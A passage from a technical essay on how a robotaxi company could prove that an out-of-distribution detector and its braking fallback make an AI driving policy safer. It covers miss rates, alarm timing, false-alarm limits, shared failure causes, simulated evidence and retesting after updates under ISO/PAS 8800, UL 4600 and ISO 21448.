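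*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. The table above is an attempt at that conversion for the taxi. Its least certain input is how often the policy would crash in unfamiliar scenes, which no standard can provide.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as non-prescriptive and emphasizing evidence-based arguments, including how well the fallback performs. A high AUROC would therefore be only part of the case, because the company also has to show what happens after an alarm. All three documents let the company set the detector's pass mark.

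### Catching the scenes that matter

In their October 2025 review of out-of-distribution detection for safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues call for measurable requirements, such as a specified false-alarm rate at a specified detection rate. As with the taxi's fallback tests, missing none of 300 independent unfamiliar scenes shows, at 95% confidence, that the detector's miss rate is below about 1%. A detector with a 1% miss rate would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300.

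Betschinske and colleagues give the same rule for test drives. To show that an event happens fewer than A times per kilometre, with a chance α of wrongly passing a bad system, a car must drive −ln(α)/A kilometres without the event. When α is 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, which is also why a limit of 1% takes about 300 scenes.

If the detector misses one scene, the company can't just keep testing until it passes. A plan that allows one miss from the start needs 473 scenes. If the company planned for 300, saw one miss and then extended the test to 473, a bad detector would get two chances to pass. With a true miss rate of 1%, its chance of passing would rise from about 5% to 7.5%.

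The result also applies only to the kinds of scene in the sample. Suppose the 300 scenes are 30 versions each of ten kinds, such as overturned trailers and loose horses, and the detector catches either every version of a kind or none. The company then has only ten independent observations, and the detector could still miss up to 26% of kinds.

Unfamiliar scenes also differ in how dangerous they are. In this example the policy crashes in only 1% of them, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three dangerous scenes. Even if the detector catches all three, the 95% confidence limit on its miss rate for dangerous scenes is 63%. The company therefore needs to test the detector on scenes in which its own policy fails. If the detector catches all of 59 independent scenes of this kind, the limit falls below 5%.

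The company should count missed scenes rather than missed frames. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a safety argument for a network that recognises traffic signs. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. A network could meet that requirement by missing a few frames of every sign, which is probably harmless, or by missing one sign in twenty completely. Hawkins can take his list of signs from British traffic regulations, but nobody has a list of unfamiliar scenes.

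No published test of a generative future model provides this evidence. Filos and colleagues came closest by examining 50 crashes per driving method, but they did not report a miss rate.

### Raising the alarm early enough

An alarm is early enough if the car can still complete its fallback. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a simple check of the distance a vehicle needs:

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + margin

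where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts and b the braking rate. Or, who heads the company STATE16, applies it to a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that it can rely on, it should not go ahead, however confident its planner is.

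At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and a 2-metre margin, the taxi needs 21 metres to brake hard at 8 metres per second squared. Braking at 3 metres per second squared gives the driver behind more time to react but requires 41 metres, so the detector has to raise the alarm three seconds before the taxi would reach the hazard.

The company should therefore record the distance at which the alarm sounded in each test scene and use the longest possible delay rather than the average. If the detector usually takes 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes one second, the taxi travels an extra 12.5 metres during the longer delay. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on out-of-distribution detection report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

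### Keeping false alarms tolerable

If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones, only about one alarm in 500 is correct. In a million scenes, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 50,000 familiar ones, so the taxi would raise a false alarm every 2 km.

Under ISO 21448, unnecessary braking is itself a hazard. Betschinske and colleagues explain that in the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is strict because most unnecessary braking doesn't lead to a collision. The standard therefore also lets a company calculate the limit by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the chance that one braking event causes harm.

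Suppose another vehicle is close behind the taxi in one of every ten alarms, and one in 400 of those drivers fails to stop in time. One alarm in 4,000 then leads to a collision, so a limit of 0.5 collisions per million kilometres allows 2,000 alarms over that distance. Since 950 of these are genuine, the detector can raise at most 1,050 false alarms, or about one per 9,500 familiar scenes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise 500,000 false alarms and cause about 125 collisions while preventing fewer than ten.

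This is the easiest of the five claims to test, because ordinary driving supplies the data. If scenes were independent, about 2,900 km without a false alarm would be enough at 95% confidence. Scenes from one drive resemble each other, so the company would need data from many drives in different weather and seasons, which it could collect.

The field still lacks a detector that meets the limit and catches most dangerous scenes. Both UMAD and the monitor from Marques and colleagues fell far short, and a stricter conformal threshold would not limit how many of those scenes a detector misses.

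### When the policy and the detector fail together

The policy crashes in 1% of unfamiliar scenes and the detector misses 5% of them. If these failures are independent, both happen in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of unfamiliar scenes, which gives 0.5 collisions per million kilometres.

Suppose that one of the policy's ten would-be crashes has a cause that also makes the detector miss the scene, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. Tested separately, the policy still fails in 1% of scenes and the detector still misses 5%. But the crash with the shared cause always happens, and the detector misses about 4.9% of the other nine, which adds 0.44 crashes on average. The total is 1.44, almost three times the figure for independent failures. That alone raises the taxi's overall figure from 1.95 to 2.80 collisions, well above its limit.

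The table repeats the calculation for larger shared causes and for a better detector. It gives the collisions per million kilometres that result from missed scenes.

| Share of the policy's crashes with a shared cause | Detector misses 5% | Detector misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 2.38 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 5.23 | 5.03 |

With no shared cause, cutting the detector's miss rate to a fifth removes four fifths of these collisions. If 10% of the crashes have a shared cause, the same improvement removes only a quarter of them. The company would then gain more from a different kind of sensor than from a better network.

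According to Betschinske and colleagues, a company may use redundancy to reduce its testing only if the components share no failure modes. The company has to analyse whether the components are independent, or include their dependence in its statistics. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

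In their review, Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it uses the monitored network's own features and a wrapper if it is separate from that network. A filter needs less computation, but if the policy's encoder turns a strange object into ordinary-looking features, both the policy and the filter will probably fail. A wrapper avoids that problem, though it may still share the policy's cameras and training data. The reviewers also judge ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime. The taxi's detector is an ensemble, so the company would have to explain why its use is an exception.

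The company can avoid assuming independence by testing the detector on scenes in which the policy fails. Testing it on the 59 scenes described earlier would measure the miss rate in those cases, whatever the cause. But at ten would-be crashes per million kilometres, the company would need 5.9 million kilometres of random driving to collect that many scenes, so most would have to come from a simulator.

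### A fallback that is safer than continuing

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, as Hodge and colleagues also stress, so the company has to compare the fallback with what the policy would have done.

If the detector meets its false-alarm limit, the taxi raises 2,000 alarms per million kilometres. Continuing would lead to a collision after 9.5 of them, or about one in 210. Braking would lead to a collision after about one in 1,400, counting both rear-end collisions and hazards the taxi fails to avoid. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, continuing would lead to a collision after only about one alarm in 53,000 and braking after about one in 4,000, so the taxi would be safer if it ignored its detector.

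To test this claim, the company could restart a simulator from the moment of each alarm and run it twice, once with the policy in control and once with the fallback. The company would count every collision, including those between other vehicles. Neither run would show what happens when hundreds of taxis stop at once, as in San Francisco, so the company would need a separate test of the whole fleet.

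*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor as a safety mechanism that detects a failure and moves the system into a safe state. For a car in traffic, no single state is safe everywhere. The company could use a mild response, such as slowing from 50 to 40 km/h, at a low threshold and brake only at a higher one. If slowing caused a collision once in a million alarms, 500,000 false alarms would cause only 0.5 collisions. The lower speed would also shorten the braking distance from 12.1 to 7.7 metres. But the taxi would slow down every 2 km, which would annoy passengers and other drivers. The lower speed would also prevent only some of the ten crashes.

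### Sampling what nobody foresaw

A company could collect examples of hazards that nobody has thought of by recording long drives on ordinary roads and asking people to label whatever was unfamiliar. It must not let the detector choose which recordings these people watch, because they would then never see the scenes the detector misses.

Random recording still leaves out many rare scenes. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unfamiliar scene and each occurs on average once per million kilometres. About 37% of the kinds would not have appeared after one million kilometres, and about 5% would still be missing after three million.

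The company doesn't know how many kinds of unfamiliar scene exist, but it can estimate what share of the next unfamiliar scenes will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of scenes. If 1,000 unfamiliar scenes include 368 such kinds, the share is about 37%. A miss rate below 1% on known kinds doesn't show how often the detector would miss scenes in that 37%. The estimate depends on what people count as a separate kind, since a loose horse and a loose cow could be one kind or two.

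Betschinske and colleagues cite research on similar measures of completeness, but warn that extra data may never achieve full coverage if the company collects them in the wrong way. For example, engineers can learn little about winter driving from a million kilometres driven in summer. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how complete a collection of scenarios should be.

Surprise tests by an assessor help too, but they don't show how often such scenes occur. Where coverage remains poor, engineers can shrink the operational design domain, which Hodge and colleagues describe as current practice. The taxi might, for example, avoid streets with major roadworks. That removes some unfamiliar scenes, although a horse can still appear on the remaining streets.

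### Whether generated scenes count as evidence

Simulation could supply dangerous scenes that the company would take too long to encounter by driving. But if the simulator uses a generative model similar to the detector's, the detector may perform differently on simulated video than on real roads.

The company can generate ordinary scenes with the same model to check whether the detector is reacting to flaws in the generated video. If the detector flags 95% of generated strange scenes and 60% of generated ordinary ones, but almost no real ordinary ones, it is mostly detecting that the video is artificial.

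A bigger problem is that the generator may not be able to produce the missing scenes. Hodge and colleagues note that developers usually generate data because their existing collection has gaps, but the generator starts from that same collection and can reinforce its biases. Large pre-trained models pose a different risk. Their training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar objects, which would compromise a detector built on them.

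Using a different kind of generator helps. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander use one language model to write scenes as structured text and a second to criticise them. A simulator then runs each scene, and the results determine whether the next scene is similar to one that exposed a weakness or is something new. This generator probably shares fewer errors with a video model, but it can still leave out things that people rarely write about.

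Arguments under ISO/PAS 8800 already use generated images. In the traffic-sign example, Hawkins uses generative AI to add rain and glare where real images are scarce, and people check a random sample of the results. Rain has known effects on a camera, so a person can judge whether generated rain looks right. Judging how an unknown hazard would look to a sensor is much harder.

Rebuilding some scenes on a test track would show how reliable the simulator is. Even if the detector gave the same result on the track and in the simulator for all 30 scenes tested, track and simulator results could still disagree in up to 10% of cases, which is twice the taxi's entire allowance for misses. A miss in a realistic simulation is therefore good evidence against the detector, but a success is weaker evidence for it.

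### Evidence after a software update

Testing the top claim directly on the road would take about 1.5 million kilometres of driving without a collision in an unfamiliar scene. One hundred taxis each driving 360 km a day would need six weeks to cover that distance. If any change to the software voided the evidence, a company that retrains its policy every month could not complete the test before its next retraining.

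A company can test new software by replaying recorded sensor data through it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common industry practice and accept that it can replace a new road test for each software change, provided the company has validated the replay. A new camera or mounting position still requires a full test. They also warn that a small change can alter a system's behaviour considerably, and that there is no standard method for partly counting results from an earlier version.

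Replaying recordings works better for some of the claims than for others. It can show whether the new detector raises an alarm and how long it takes, but not whether a new fallback avoids a collision, because other vehicles in a recording don't react. What the company has to repeat depends on what it changed:

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy, same detector | Which scenes the policy fails in, and whether the detector catches them |
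| New detector, same policy | Misses, false alarms, delays and shared failures |
| New camera or mounting position | Everything that depends on the sensors, including the fallback |
| New city | Kinds of unfamiliar scene, false alarms and places to stop |

The first row is easy to overlook because if only the policy changes, the detector's AUROC on a fixed set of unfamiliar scenes stays the same. But the new policy may crash in different scenes, including some that the detector has always missed.

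Test scenes also stop being unfamiliar once the detector has been trained on similar ones. If the detector misses a fallen tree, its developers will want to add fallen trees to the training data. After that, testing it on the old recordings of fallen trees shows only that it has learned them. Hawkins therefore has people outside the development team create the verification data, and the company would need a steady supply of scenes that its developers have never seen.

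ISO/PAS 8800 includes sections on periodically re-evaluating the argument and on retraining, revalidating and reapproving the system. After an update, the company can therefore keep old evidence in its safety case, but it has to justify each piece.

### Using the detector only to choose data

The company could instead keep the detector out of the car's decisions and use it to choose which recordings people review. A false alarm then wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time. A miss does not make the car less safe than it would be without a detector, although the company loses a chance to learn from the scene.

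Suppose reviewers can watch 1,000 scenes a day. If they choose scenes at random, they find an unfamiliar one about every ten days. If they watch only scenes flagged by the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, they find about two a day, or 19 times as many. A detector that caught only 40% of unfamiliar scenes, with the same false-alarm rate, would still find eight times as many as random choice. The 95% detector would have caused 125 collisions per million kilometres if it had controlled the brakes.

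The proof required is correspondingly simple. The company gives reviewers a mixture of flagged and random scenes without telling them which is which, then compares how many useful scenes they find in each group. The company doesn't have to show that the detector's failures are independent of the policy's or that the fallback is safe.

Speed also matters much less, because the computer can examine a recording after the drive. Surprise becomes more practical, since the outcome is already on the recording. At two minutes per scene, Vista's score would still need 500 graphics processors running continuously to cover 100 taxis driving ten hours a day, so a company would probably first narrow down the recordings with a score that needs less computing.

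Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers can assess novel scenes after a drive and add them to later training data, and *Taming Silent Failures* proposes using logged violations in a similar way. Both fit the monitoring in service that ISO 21448 requires. The company should still have reviewers watch randomly chosen recordings, perhaps a tenth of the total, because otherwise any kind of scene the detector always misses would stay out of both the training data and the tests.

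The weaker standard of proof applies only while the company uses the detector to find problems. If the safety case cites a low number of flagged scenes as evidence that unfamiliar scenes are rare, the detector's misses matter again. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches half of them, unfamiliar scenes would seem half as common as they are.
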